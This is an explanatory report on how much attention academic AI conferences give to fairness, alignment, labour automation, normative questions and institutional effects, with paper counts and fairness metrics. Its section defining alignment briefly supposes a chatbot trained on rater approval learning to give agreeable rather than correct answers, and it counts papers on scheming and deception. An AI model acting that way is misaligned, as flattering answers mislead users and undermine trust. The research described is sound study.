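# Which Topics Academic AI Research Studies and Which It Neglects

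## Conferences, courses and the five topics compared

Academic research on artificial intelligence (AI) covers the social questions the technology raises, but very unevenly. Some of these questions fill sessions at the field's largest conferences every year, while others hardly appear there, though economists or philosophers may be writing about them at length. Five topics show the range: fairness and discrimination, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), the automation of work, normative questions about what people ought to do or value, and the effects of advanced AI on institutions such as courts and parliaments. Measuring how much attention each topic gets mostly means counting papers at AI conferences, and sometimes university courses, so the results depend a good deal on how those conferences work.

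### Why AI researchers publish at conferences

Computing researchers publish their finished work at conferences, while researchers in most other disciplines use conferences to discuss work in progress and publish the results in journals. At computing conferences, researchers submit complete papers, reviewers reject most of them, and the proceedings become the permanent record. *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) cites a German Research Foundation report that describes computer science as the only field where conference papers are this central.

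Publishing at conferences needed defending at first, because university promotion committees counted journal articles. In 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, made the case for conferences in a memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. According to the memo, a conference paper reached print in seven months, against one to two years for a journal article, and drew four or five evaluations rather than two or three. Its authors also presented it to their peers. The memo acknowledged that conference papers had tight page limits and that there was little time to polish them. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, later judged that the memo had "legitimized" conferences as the field's primary means of publication. CRA's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating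 Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) rates conference papers "on par with or preferred to journals".

The arrangement also appealed to companies. Tapolcai and colleagues point out that a firm can quickly survey a year's most important results at a conference, and that large firms spend considerable money supporting the leading ones. In *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, Azad and Banu (2024) counted 87,137 papers at eleven leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2023.

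### How a paper gets in, and why it matters

One example is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which is among the largest AI conferences. Under the rules of NeurIPS (2026), authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, not counting references and appendices. They state what type of contribution it makes, such as a theoretical one, and fill in a checklist covering issues such as reproducibility and research ethics. Reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves, bid for the papers they would like to review. Each reviewer marks a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). The authors then read and answer the reviews. After the reviewers discuss the paper, an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends a decision and discusses it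 with a more senior colleague.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew about 5,000 of the others, so the rate among papers that received a decision was closer to 39%. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. If acceptance rates held roughly steady, a topic whose papers doubled over those five years would still have become a smaller share of the conference.

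How much of the selection is luck? A paper typically gets only three to five scores, by the account in *Rejoinder* (2026), an article on peer review at machine-learning conferences. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times, as Arbuzov and colleagues recount, the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. (Two committees choosing a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on about three-quarters of them, so the reviewers were doing something, just not very much near the borderline.)

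For one author this is close to a lottery. It matters less for a count of topics, because luck should roughly even out over hundreds of papers. A distaste for a topic that most reviewers share would not even out, and the two-committee experiments could not have revealed it because both committees would have shared it. Such a distaste is plausible. In explaining their policies for 2027, the ICLR programme chairs say a paper is judged on whether its claims are correct and whether they are significant. They call the judgment of significance "entirely subjective" and attribute it to a research community's "collective taste". NeurIPS warns area chairs that "unfashionable subjects" often do not get fair treatment.

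Having a paper accepted at a conference can affect a researcher's career, funding and degree. The ICLR chairs write that institutions allocate resources such as jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power partly on the basis of peer review, because the real impact of research often becomes clear only years later. One advert on the 2025 NeurIPS careers page, for a research scientist at a maker of driving software, requires either several publications "in top conferences or journals" or equivalent industry experience. Tapolcai and colleagues mention that the Technion, a university in Israel, requires doctoral candidates to have a first-author paper at a top conference before they can defend their thesis.

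Conferences do not decide careers everywhere. The same authors know of only three doctoral schools in Hungary that explicitly recognise good conference papers, and they write that a young computer scientist there has to choose between journals for a career at home and conferences for one abroad. Where conferences do decide careers, a student's thesis topic affects which reviewers judge the work and how likely they are to accept it. This probably influences which topics students pick.

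### Mainstream conferences, ethics conferences and courses

The mainstream conferences are the large ones on machine learning and language processing. Besides NeurIPS and ICLR, they include ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), AAAI (the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), and the language-technology conferences ACL and EMNLP. Papers on social questions compete there with papers on faster training methods and better image recognition.

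Researchers founded three much smaller conferences for work on AI's social effects. FAccT (the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society) both first met in 2018, and EAAMO (Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization) followed in 2021. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists publish there alongside computer scientists. A study of discrimination in lending software could go to one of these or to a larger conference, so a count that leaves out the ethics conferences will miss some of the research. Including them, however, almost inevitably raises the figures for social topics, because the conferences exist to cover those topics.

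In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) note that workshops on subjects such as fairness and misinformation are becoming regular events at the big conferences. Counts of conference papers may leave out these small side meetings, as Tapolcai and colleagues did for Hungary because they considered side events too different from the main programme. A topic presented mainly in workshops will then look smaller than it is.

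University courses provide different evidence from conference programmes, which list work that researchers have recently finished and got past reviewers. Teachers design a syllabus around what they think newcomers should know, and most students see it before they have settled on a research topic. There is no particular reason to expect courses and conferences to cover the same topics.

### What the five topics cover

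Fairness research studies whether AI systems treat people or groups unequally, and how to prevent it. A typical question is whether a program that ranks job applications gives the same CV a lower score when the name on it is a woman's. Fairness is part of AI ethics, the wider study of how AI harms people and groups, which also covers loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for.

Alignment belongs to a different group of topics, AI safety. AI safety researchers try to prevent highly capable systems from acting against the interests of users or society, being misused, or escaping control. Within AI safety, alignment research tries to make systems pursue what people intend. For example, if a company trains a chatbot by rewarding answers that human raters like, an alignment researcher would ask whether the chatbot learns to give correct answers or only agreeable ones.

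Labour automation is the replacement or reshaping of paid human work by AI. A call centre that gives its staff an AI assistant might go on to hire fewer people, or it might keep the same number and answer more calls. Researchers have to check employment records to find out, and most machine-learning papers don't do that.

Normative questions are about what people ought to do or value, rather than what is true or what works. One example is whether it is acceptable for a hospital to follow a diagnostic program that is more accurate than its doctors if nobody can explain to the patient how the program reached its conclusion. More data on accuracy would help answer this question but would not be enough to settle it.

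Institutional effects are the changes advanced AI brings to courts, legislatures, firms, universities and the press, and to the balance of power among them. For example, if AI lets anyone draft a plausible bill in an afternoon, a parliament might gain influence over the government, or lobbyists might gain influence over the parliament.

The topics overlap, especially on normative questions. Researchers have to decide which inequalities are wrong before they can call an unequal outcome unfair, and whose intentions count before they can align a system with what people intend. A paper can therefore belong to two topics or, probably more often, rest on a normative choice that its authors never discuss. Broader categories include still more work. Markus and colleagues, for instance, count technical papers that apply AI to public problems, such as detecting hate speech, as "societal", as well as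 work on fairness and safety.

### Agenda-setting and undone science

Agenda-setting is the process by which some questions come to seem worth researching and others do not. It can happen without anyone being in charge. A funder announces a programme, a company releases a dataset, a reviewer finds a question dull, or a supervisor steers a student elsewhere, and over some years such events shape which topics the field studies.

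Sociologists of science use the term "undone science" for research that a social movement or civic organisation has identified as worth doing, but that nobody funds, finishes or pays much attention to (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010, *Undone Science*). For example, according to *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, mainstream medical and drug research neglected rare diseases for a long time, until patients' associations drew medical and political attention to them.

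Research counts as undone science only if somebody wants it, so a gap that no one has noticed does not qualify, however important it might be. If a trade union asks what AI will do to its members' jobs and finds nobody studying the question, that research is undone science.

Which research counts as undone depends on who is judging, as the cases collected by Frickel and colleagues show. In one case, North American regulators and manufacturers tested industrial chemicals containing chlorine individually and restricted the ones they could prove harmful. Greenpeace and a joint US–Canadian advisory commission objected that there were far too many to test this way and wanted precautions against the whole class. Advocates of a phase-out pressed for systematic research into alternatives. The critics saw the lack of that research as a glaring omission, while an industry spokesman dismissed judging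 the chemicals as a class as "non-science". Allies can disagree too. Some breast-cancer campaigners wanted more research on environmental causes of the disease, but most of the movement, which had close ties to established cancer research, did not share that priority.

Frickel and colleagues see research agendas as the outcome of a struggle among academic scientists, government funders, industry and civil society. Money matters a great deal but is not the only influence. One study they draw on is based on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they had avoided. Formal prohibitions explained some of this avoidance, but the researchers more often described unwritten rules, which they had learned by watching a colleague get into trouble. Some who studied alcoholism said they wanted to test programmes that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, but considered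 the idea politically taboo.

All this rests on four small sets of case studies, three of them about health and the environment, and the authors leave open how far the pattern holds in other sciences. They are a source of good questions about AI research, such as who wanted this work and what stopped it, but not evidence about the answers.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

People who call a topic neglected may mean different things. Some mean only that its papers make up a small percentage of all papers accepted at the same conferences in the same year. Others make the stronger claim that this share is too small for the topic's importance. Still others mean that one discipline neglects it, as when computer scientists ignore a question that economists often study.

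A count of papers can show directly that a topic receives a small share of research, though someone must decide which papers belong to the topic. Showing that the share is too small also requires judging how important the topic is and whether more research would help, because adding researchers is a poor choice if they can make no progress, even on a grave problem. Showing that one discipline ignores what another studies requires searching the other discipline's journals, which a count of AI conference papers leaves out.

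Disciplines seem to differ in how often they study societal questions. Markus and colleagues examined about 102,000 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. Among papers by computer scientists and engineers alone, 8% had a mainly societal research question, compared with 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. This could be because such colleagues change what a team asks, or because people who already have a social question seek them out.

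An invented example shows how a topic can be neglected in one of the three meanings but not in another. Suppose the mainstream conferences accept 20,000 papers in a year, and only ten of them, or 0.05%, deal with how translation software affects translators' pay. Suppose also that labour economists publish 200 articles on the question that year. The topic is then neglected at AI conferences but not by scholarship as a whole. An economist might well say that ten papers are plenty, since the evidence lies in wage records and machine-learning researchers have little to add. A translators' union might answer that wage records only describe the past, and that the people who build the software are the ones who could say what it will do in five years. If the union is right, ten papers are too few, but counting conference papers can't settle whether it is right.

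## How large each topic is at the main conferences

About 2.6% of the papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 were on fairness, about 0.8% on alignment and about 0.5% on normative questions. Papers mainly about labour made up less than 0.1%, as did papers about AI in public bodies. These figures come from one count. Other counts of papers at much the same conferences produced quite different figures, especially for AI safety, the field that includes alignment. Some of the differences are easy to trace, and others come from how the counters defined safety.

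### Four counts and how they work

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 1,521 papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, FAccT and AIES) in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024 and 329 in 2019. The count comes from keyword searches under four headings. Security and safety was the largest, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). A paper can fall under more than one heading, so these add up to 1,756.

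The results depend heavily on the keyword lists. Stanford HAI looked for security and safety papers with words such as "safety", "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and "adversarial attack", but also "fraud detection" and "forensic analysis". "Interpretability" is on the transparency list, but no list includes "alignment" or anything about jobs, courts or parliaments. People checked the papers found with the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest from their titles and abstracts. The lists still seem to miss a fair amount of research on AI's social effects, since they pick up only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES, two conferences that exist to discuss those effects.

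An online tracker of AI safety papers, launched in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019. A language model sorts each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general work on capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet met.

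*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) has the widest-ranging of the recent counts by topic. Silva and Oduro counted papers to test their argument that AI safety research leaves out harm to Black people. They analysed 69,290 main-programme papers from 2020 to 2025, covering the six conferences in the Stanford count as well as ACL, EMNLP, EAAMO and NAACL (the language-processing conference for the Americas). They left out workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some safety work appears.

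Silva and Oduro had a language model sort the papers in two stages. The model first used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning, with instructions to favour ethics or safety in unclear cases. That left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, a newer version of the model reread these with a much longer prompt and judged how central the ethical or safety concern was. It removed papers that raised the concern only in passing and kept 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Without the second stage, safety would have made up 4.6% of all papers over the six years instead of 3.1%.

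Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together, and had to find the papers first. They started from 102,329 papers in twelve sets of proceedings, workshops included, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. To see how well this worked, they tried the keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled themselves. The search caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. Its false-positive rates, however, were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so roughly half of the papers that did not belong got through anyway. (The lists included words like "testing", "validation" and "transparency", so this is not very surprising.)

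Because of those rates, Roytburg and Miller added a language model as a second filter, which cut 11,831 keyword matches to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. That is a good result, but the filter kept 98% of the matches from ICLR and only 53% of those from NeurIPS. It is hard to see why, since the two conferences publish similar papers. The data also lack NeurIPS and ICML for 2025, so this count does not show how large safety was that year.

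### One year, three numbers

For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 641 papers on security and safety, the tracker lists 744 on safety, and Silva and Oduro counted 1,282, twice the Stanford figure. The counts differ partly because they cover different conferences and partly because they use different definitions of safety.

The tracker lists 744 safety papers out of 12,249 (6.1%), and Silva and Oduro count 1,282 out of 20,160 (6.4%), so the shares are nearly the same. At the tracker's 6.1%, a set of 20,160 papers would include about 1,225 safety papers. The choice of conferences therefore accounts for about 480 of the 538 papers between the two counts, and how the papers were sorted accounts for only about 60. This assumes that safety is about as common at AAAI and the language conferences as at the tracker's three, which seems likely but is untested.

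Stanford HAI found fewer safety papers than the tracker, even though it covers six conferences that accepted 30% more papers than the tracker's three (about 15,900 in 2025, by Silva and Oduro's totals). At a rate of 6.4%, those six conferences would have had about 1,010 safety papers. So of the 641 more papers that Silva and Oduro counted than Stanford, about 270 come from the four conferences that Stanford leaves out, and about 370 from differences in definitions and method.

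Interpretability probably explains most of the 370-paper difference. Silva and Oduro count it as safety when it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, while Stanford counts it as transparency. In 2025, interpretability and a little work on monitoring made up 32.5% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Removing a third of their 1,010 papers leaves about 680, close to Stanford's 641.

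The two lists are probably close in length partly by coincidence, since they can contain rather different papers. Stanford's keywords bring in papers that Silva and Oduro exclude, such as work on detecting fraud or on fooling image-recognition programs, and they can miss an alignment paper whose abstract never uses the word "safety".

The choice of conferences affects the share of ethics papers much more than the share of safety papers. In Silva and Oduro's figures for 2025, ethics makes up 6.0% of papers across all ten conferences but 4.2% without the three ethics conferences. Safety stays at 6.4% either way, because 97% of safety papers over the six years appeared at the mainstream conferences.

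### What people are willing to call safety

Definitions can matter even more than the 2025 example suggests. Silva and Oduro use a narrow definition, which covers research on making highly capable systems interpretable, aligned or secure, against dangers such as misuse, loss of control, and help with building weapons of mass destruction. They chose it because AI companies use it to decide which risks require them to act. Roytburg and Miller asked their language model for work on keeping advanced systems "robust, reliable", and behaving as intended, which includes much more research.

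To see what difference this made, Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers by title across the two datasets. Roytburg and Miller's model classified 2,091 of these papers as ethics, and Silva and Oduro's model classified 81% of those the same way. Roytburg and Miller's model classified 1,882 as safety, but Silva and Oduro's classified only 27% of those as safety and put the rest under reliability (31%), general machine learning (32%) and ethics (10%).

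Two careful teams reviewing the same papers agreed on about four in five ethics papers but barely one in four safety papers. Some of the disputed papers study the robustness of ordinary systems, which is an older sense of "safety". Others use the word in a different sense, for example to describe trial-and-error training that keeps a system from taking reckless actions. Whether such papers belong in a count of safety research depends on what the count is for. A government looking for advice on a misbehaving chatbot may want the narrow list, but the wide one would be more useful for finding people who can make a medical scanner dependable.

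An older estimate uses a broader definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, looked at AI publications of all kinds with English titles or abstracts, not just papers from selected conferences. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research, with growth of 315% over those years. Its prominent clusters of safety research included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. Silva and Oduro, who compare safety with ethics, would classify the first two as ethics. The difference between ETO's 2% and the 6.4% for 2025 therefore doesn't show that safety research tripled.

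### Flat at 8%, or up 13-fold

Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI made up about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025. It describes this share as flat since 2019, except at AAAI, where it was about 13% in 2024. By contrast, safety's share grew 25-fold between 2019 and 2026 in the tracker's data. Silva and Oduro report that it grew 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the number of safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 to 1,282.

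One reason is that the multiples start from very small numbers. The tracker's language model found nine safety papers in 2019. If it had found twelve, the 25-fold growth would have been 19-fold. The two multiples also cover different years. Between 2020 and 2025, the tracker's share rose from 0.7% to 6.1%, a bit under ninefold, while Silva and Oduro's rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. These are rises of 5.4 and 5.9 percentage points, so the two counts are closer than the 25-fold and 13-fold figures suggest.

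Another reason is that Stanford's 8% covers all of responsible AI, most of which is fairness, privacy and transparency, so a small part can grow quickly without changing the total much. This does not fully explain the difference, because a rise of nearly six points should be noticeable in a total of 8%. In Silva and Oduro's data, the combined share of ethics and safety did rise noticeably, from 5.1% of papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025.

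The rest of the explanation probably lies in what Stanford's keywords were already picking up in 2020. Stanford HAI found about 170 papers on security and safety at six conferences that year, when Silva and Oduro found 34 on safety at eight (NAACL and EAAMO did not meet in 2020). Words like "adversarial attack" and "security" bring in a literature that was sizeable well before most people had used a chatbot. For example, many researchers were studying how small changes to a picture could make a program misidentify it. If that older work has grown more slowly than the conferences themselves, its shrinking share would offset the newer safety papers that the keywords do catch. On this reading, Stanford's security and safety papers went from about 3.1% of the six conferences' output in 2020 to 4.0% in 2025, using Silva and Oduro's totals for the number of accepted papers. (Stanford's published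 percentages for each conference, applied to the same totals, give about 1,480 responsible-AI papers for 2025 against its actual 1,521, so the totals are close enough for this.)

Responsible AI's share of accepted papers at the six conferences fell from about 10.9% in 2024 to about 9.5% in 2025. The number of responsible-AI papers increased by 19%, but the total number of accepted papers increased by about 36%.

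One of Silva and Oduro's classification rules adds to the growth they find in safety research. They count research on fooling a model as reliability if the target is a narrow image-recognition system, and as safety if it is a large language model. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore have moved into safety without much change in methods or motives. Papers on attacks and defences, including red-teaming, make up 25% of all the safety papers they count, so most of the increase would remain even if all of these papers were counted as safety only because of this rule.

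The growth in research on highly capable systems is therefore real, and the timing supports this. Safety rose from 1.5% of papers in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 in Silva and Oduro's data, and from 1.5% to 4.2% in the tracker's. Stanford HAI's count also jumped between those years, from 276 papers to 521, despite its different keywords and older stock of security papers. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of papers throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025.

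### How far to trust the sorting

A language model that sorts papers can make systematic mistakes, so Silva and Oduro had a second model from a different developer repeat the work on samples of 400 and 454 papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in ethics or safety at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. (Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) When both models placed a paper in a broad topic group within either class, such as "fairness and discrimination", they chose the same group 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83.

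They did worse on whether the concern was central enough for a paper to count. Agreement was again 85%, but most papers pass this test, and two models waving papers through would often agree by luck. Here luck alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of papers, and kappa was only 0.46. Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label, and it affects every total they report. They also give another measure, which copes better with lopsided labels, and on that one the score is 0.79. (Roytburg and Miller claim a kappa of 0.925 for their two human checkers. Since the two agreed on 111 of 120 papers, which is 92.5%, that figure looks like plain agreement with no correction for chance.)

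One of the authors then reviewed 131 disagreements between the models and agreed with the original labels in 96 of them, or 73%. The original model did badly on the first-stage decisions, where the author agreed with it in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, it had kept papers it should have dropped, an error the second stage is meant to correct. The author agreed with it in 29 of 34 cases about whether the concern was central enough. These checks are better than what many such counts offer, but they cover only papers on which the models disagreed, so they would miss any paper that both models mislabeled in the same way.

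The tracker's figure of 6.1% for 2025 is only weak confirmation of Silva and Oduro's 6.4%, because the two projects used similar categories and methods. All 17 of the tracker's safety categories appear among Silva and Oduro's 19, and the names of the four main classes nearly match, including the phrase "frontier & misalignment" attached to safety. Both projects used DeepSeek models and gave them only titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro write that they adapted their categories from published research agendas, including one from the AI company Anthropic, and they do not cite the tracker. The tracker's makers may have drawn on the same agendas, or one scheme may be based on the other. Either way, a gap in the categories would affect both counts, so their agreement is mainly evidence that the procedure gives stable results when different people run it.

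Estimates for small categories are even less stable. The tracker has 55 papers on testing models for dangerous capabilities and 34 on scheming and deception, while Silva and Oduro have 11 and 14, respectively, from more than three times as many conferences. The tracker includes 2026, a big year for safety research, and Silva and Oduro have an extra category that may have absorbed some evaluations, but the fivefold difference in dangerous-capability papers is still large. Counts for any category with only a few dozen papers therefore deserve some caution.

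### The five topics compared

Of the four counts, only Silva and Oduro's has categories that come close to covering all five topics. None of Stanford's headings covers labour or institutions, and the tracker subdivides only its safety papers. Roytburg and Miller had keywords for job automation and economic displacement, but they sorted their papers only into safety, ethics and a mixture of the two.

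The table gives two counts for each topic: a narrower one that covers only the closest categories, and a broader one that adds neighbouring categories. Choosing the categories involves some judgment. For alignment, the narrower count combines work on training models to behave as intended, on supervising systems whose output people cannot easily check ("scalable oversight"), and on the theory of how ideal agents reason ("agent foundations").

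| Topic | Closest categories used by Silva and Oduro | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of 69,290 | More generous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Allocative fairness; representational harms and social bias; quality-of-service disparities | 1,778 | 2.6% | 1,863 (2.7%), with bias audits and anti-discrimination law |
| Alignment | Alignment training; scalable oversight; agent foundations | 548 | 0.8% | 2,182 (3.1%), with all other AI safety |
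| Normative questions | Normative and philosophical foundations | 313 | 0.5% | No obvious neighbour |
| Labour automation | Labor and data work | 58 | 0.08% | No obvious neighbour |
| Institutional effects | Public-sector AI | 25 | 0.04% | 352 (0.5%), with regulation and with misinformation |

Each paper has one main label in these figures, so a paper on two topics counts toward only one. For example, a study finding that a hiring program rejects older applicants and has replaced half of a firm's recruiters would probably count under fairness but not labour. Silva and Oduro's model recorded an optional second category, but the totals use only the first. The model read only titles and abstracts, so moral argument in the body of a paper did not affect its label.

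Research on labour and institutions is also hard to count because the scheme defines ethics as research on harm that AI does to people and groups. Papers with no ethics, safety or reliability focus went into general machine learning, which nobody sorted by topic. A paper that predicts which office tasks a language model can take over, without calling this good or bad, could easily have been put there. The category "labor and data work" also includes research on the people who label training data, which has little to do with automation. The true number for labour automation could therefore be higher or lower than 58.

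The institutional row is the least reliable. Silva and Oduro have no category for AI's effects on courts, legislatures or the balance of power among them, and "public-sector AI" is only the closest match. The broader count of 352 mostly adds papers on regulating AI and on misinformation. Some of these are surely about effects on institutions, but a paper proposing a standard for AI audits, for example, is about how institutions should govern AI rather than how AI affects them.

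Pooling six years also hides how quickly the topics' shares have changed. Half of the 69,290 papers date from 2024 and 2025. Safety accounts for 3.1% of papers over the whole period, less than half its share in 2025. A table for 2025 alone would very likely show a larger share for alignment.

Fairness has about 30 times as many papers as labour, and no plausible amount of mislabelling would close that gap. The order of the last three topics is much less certain. With the generous count, institutional effects would move from last place to just ahead of normative questions. Labour would then draw level with both if about 250 of the roughly 61,000 papers set aside in the first stage were about work.

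## Fairness and discrimination

Fairness is by far the largest of the five topics in Silva and Oduro's count, but before about 2015 it was hard to interest computer scientists in it. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior fairness researchers in Europe. One remembered searching the web for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair for analysts. Another called the first few years "a relatively tough period" because most machine-learning researchers did not see the problem as important.

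### From entrance exams to COMPAS

Other disciplines studied fairness long before computer science did. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and government programmes, researchers began to study whether university entrance tests and hiring procedures were fair. According to the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), by the 1970s they had worked out many of the definitions that computer scientists use today and noticed that some of them conflict. They never agreed on what fairness was or whether anyone should try to quantify it.

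Computer scientists were publishing on discrimination in data mining by 2008. A research community began to form around FAT/ML, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency that met alongside ICML. The workshop later grew into the FAccT conference, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021).

Then the subject reached the news. On 23 May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published an article on COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. US judges use it when deciding whom to release. ProPublica found a higher rate of false positives among African Americans than among white defendants, as *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) recounts. In other words, among people who did not go on to reoffend, the program had more often rated the Black ones as dangerous.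 The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. That October, four academics wrote in the Washington Post that the charge of bias was less clear than it looked. (Both sides had their sums right, more or less, which is what made the dispute interesting to mathematicians.)

The second famous case was *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They looked at gender and skin colour together and found that the programs made far more mistakes on Black women than on white men. An average over all women would have hidden part of that gap. Their paper appeared in 2018 at the first FAccT, a small meeting then called FAT*. AIES started the same year and was several times larger. In March 2018 about fifty experts met in Philadelphia to assess the field. Their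 report, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), describes an "explosion" of interest in a science that was still "nascent".

Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, collected 1,570 fairness papers by computer scientists and legal scholars. They noticed that papers on criminal risk scores became more common after the ProPublica article, and papers on hiring after the news in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that preferred men. The timing is consistent with the scandals causing the boom, but the whole field was growing in those years, so most subjects within it would have shown a rise.

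There is no good count of the early growth of fairness research. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) counts 70 AI and robotics papers from 2019 with ethics-related words in their titles. Its list of words includes "machine bias", which was ProPublica's headline, but it also includes "fooling", "secure" and "workforce", and it omits "fairness".

### A complaint that fits in a formula

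A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories such as "lend" and "don't lend". Computer scientists routinely train classifiers to make as few errors as possible while obeying some constraint, so they know how to work on a complaint that a program is unfair if it can be written as a constraint.

The obvious constraint is to hide race or sex from the program. It doesn't work, because other data, such as an address, can give the hidden fact away. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compare several constraints on the results instead:

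- Demographic parity requires the program to select the same proportion of each group: Pr(selected | group A) = Pr(selected | group B).
- Equal opportunity requires this only among people who are in fact qualified: Pr(selected | qualified, group A) = Pr(selected | qualified, group B).
- Equalized odds requires it among the qualified and, separately, among the unqualified.

The company defended COMPAS using another criterion, predictive parity, which requires that the people a program selects be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group.

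Suppose two groups of 100 people each apply for something, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A perfect classifier selects exactly those 70 people, which violates demographic parity. To achieve parity while still filling 70 places, a classifier has to select 35 people from each group, so it rejects 15 qualified people in group A and accepts 15 unqualified people in group B. The table shows this result and two other ways of choosing, with group A's figure first in each cell.

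| How the program selects | Share of group selected | Share of qualified people selected | Share of unqualified people selected | Share of those selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 50% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 35 from each group | 35% / 35% | 70% / 100% | 0% / 19% | 100% / 57% |
| Lottery for 35 places in each group | 35% / 35% | 35% / 35% | 35% / 35% | 50% / 20% |
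| Classifier that makes some mistakes | 50% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 80% / 80% |

Taking 35 from each group satisfies demographic parity but breaks the other three criteria. A qualified person in group A has a 70% chance of being selected, while one in group B is certain to be, so equal opportunity and equalized odds both fail. Predictive parity also fails, because 100% of those selected from group A are qualified, compared with 57% from group B. The lottery satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but only by ignoring who is qualified. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) cites a proof that those two criteria can hold together only if the groups contain equal proportions of qualified people or the predictions are useless.

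The last row explains the quarrel over COMPAS. Read "selected" as "rated high risk" and "qualified" as "later rearrested". The ratings are equally reliable for both groups, at 80%, as the company said of its own. Yet among people who are never rearrested, the program flags 20% in group A and only 5% in group B, which is the kind of gap ProPublica found. Nobody has to tamper with anything for this to happen. If a share *p* of a group is rearrested, the program flags a share *t* of those people, and a share *v* of everyone it flags is rearrested, then the false positive rate must be

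*t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

With *t* and *v* both at 80%, this is 20% when *p* is a half and 5% when *p* is a fifth. As long as the program makes mistakes and the groups' rearrest rates differ, someone has to choose which of these numbers to equalise. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

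Hardt and colleagues wanted a fairness criterion that a perfect classifier would always satisfy. Equalized odds and equal opportunity meet this requirement, but demographic parity does not. To enforce either of the first two, their method adjusts the decisions of an already trained classifier, using different cut-offs for different groups and sometimes a random draw. For a yes-or-no classifier, finding the best adjustment means solving a small optimisation problem with four unknowns. The method needs only the predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group, so a bank could apply it without rebuilding its system, and an outsider with the same data could check the result.

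Fahimi and colleagues call this kind of problem "doable", a term from the sociology of science for a problem that fits the staff, data, skills and funding a laboratory already has. Early researchers could win over sceptical colleagues by showing them a dataset in which a program discriminated, and a fairness metric let others compare methods on the same data. One of the ten interviewees thought that computer scientists should keep to statistical questions and leave the "political" ones alone, while another complained that colleagues saw fairness as "just another machine learning problem". Ten people, most of them from one EU-funded project, can't represent the field, but their account fits what researchers have published since.

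### Present size and make-up

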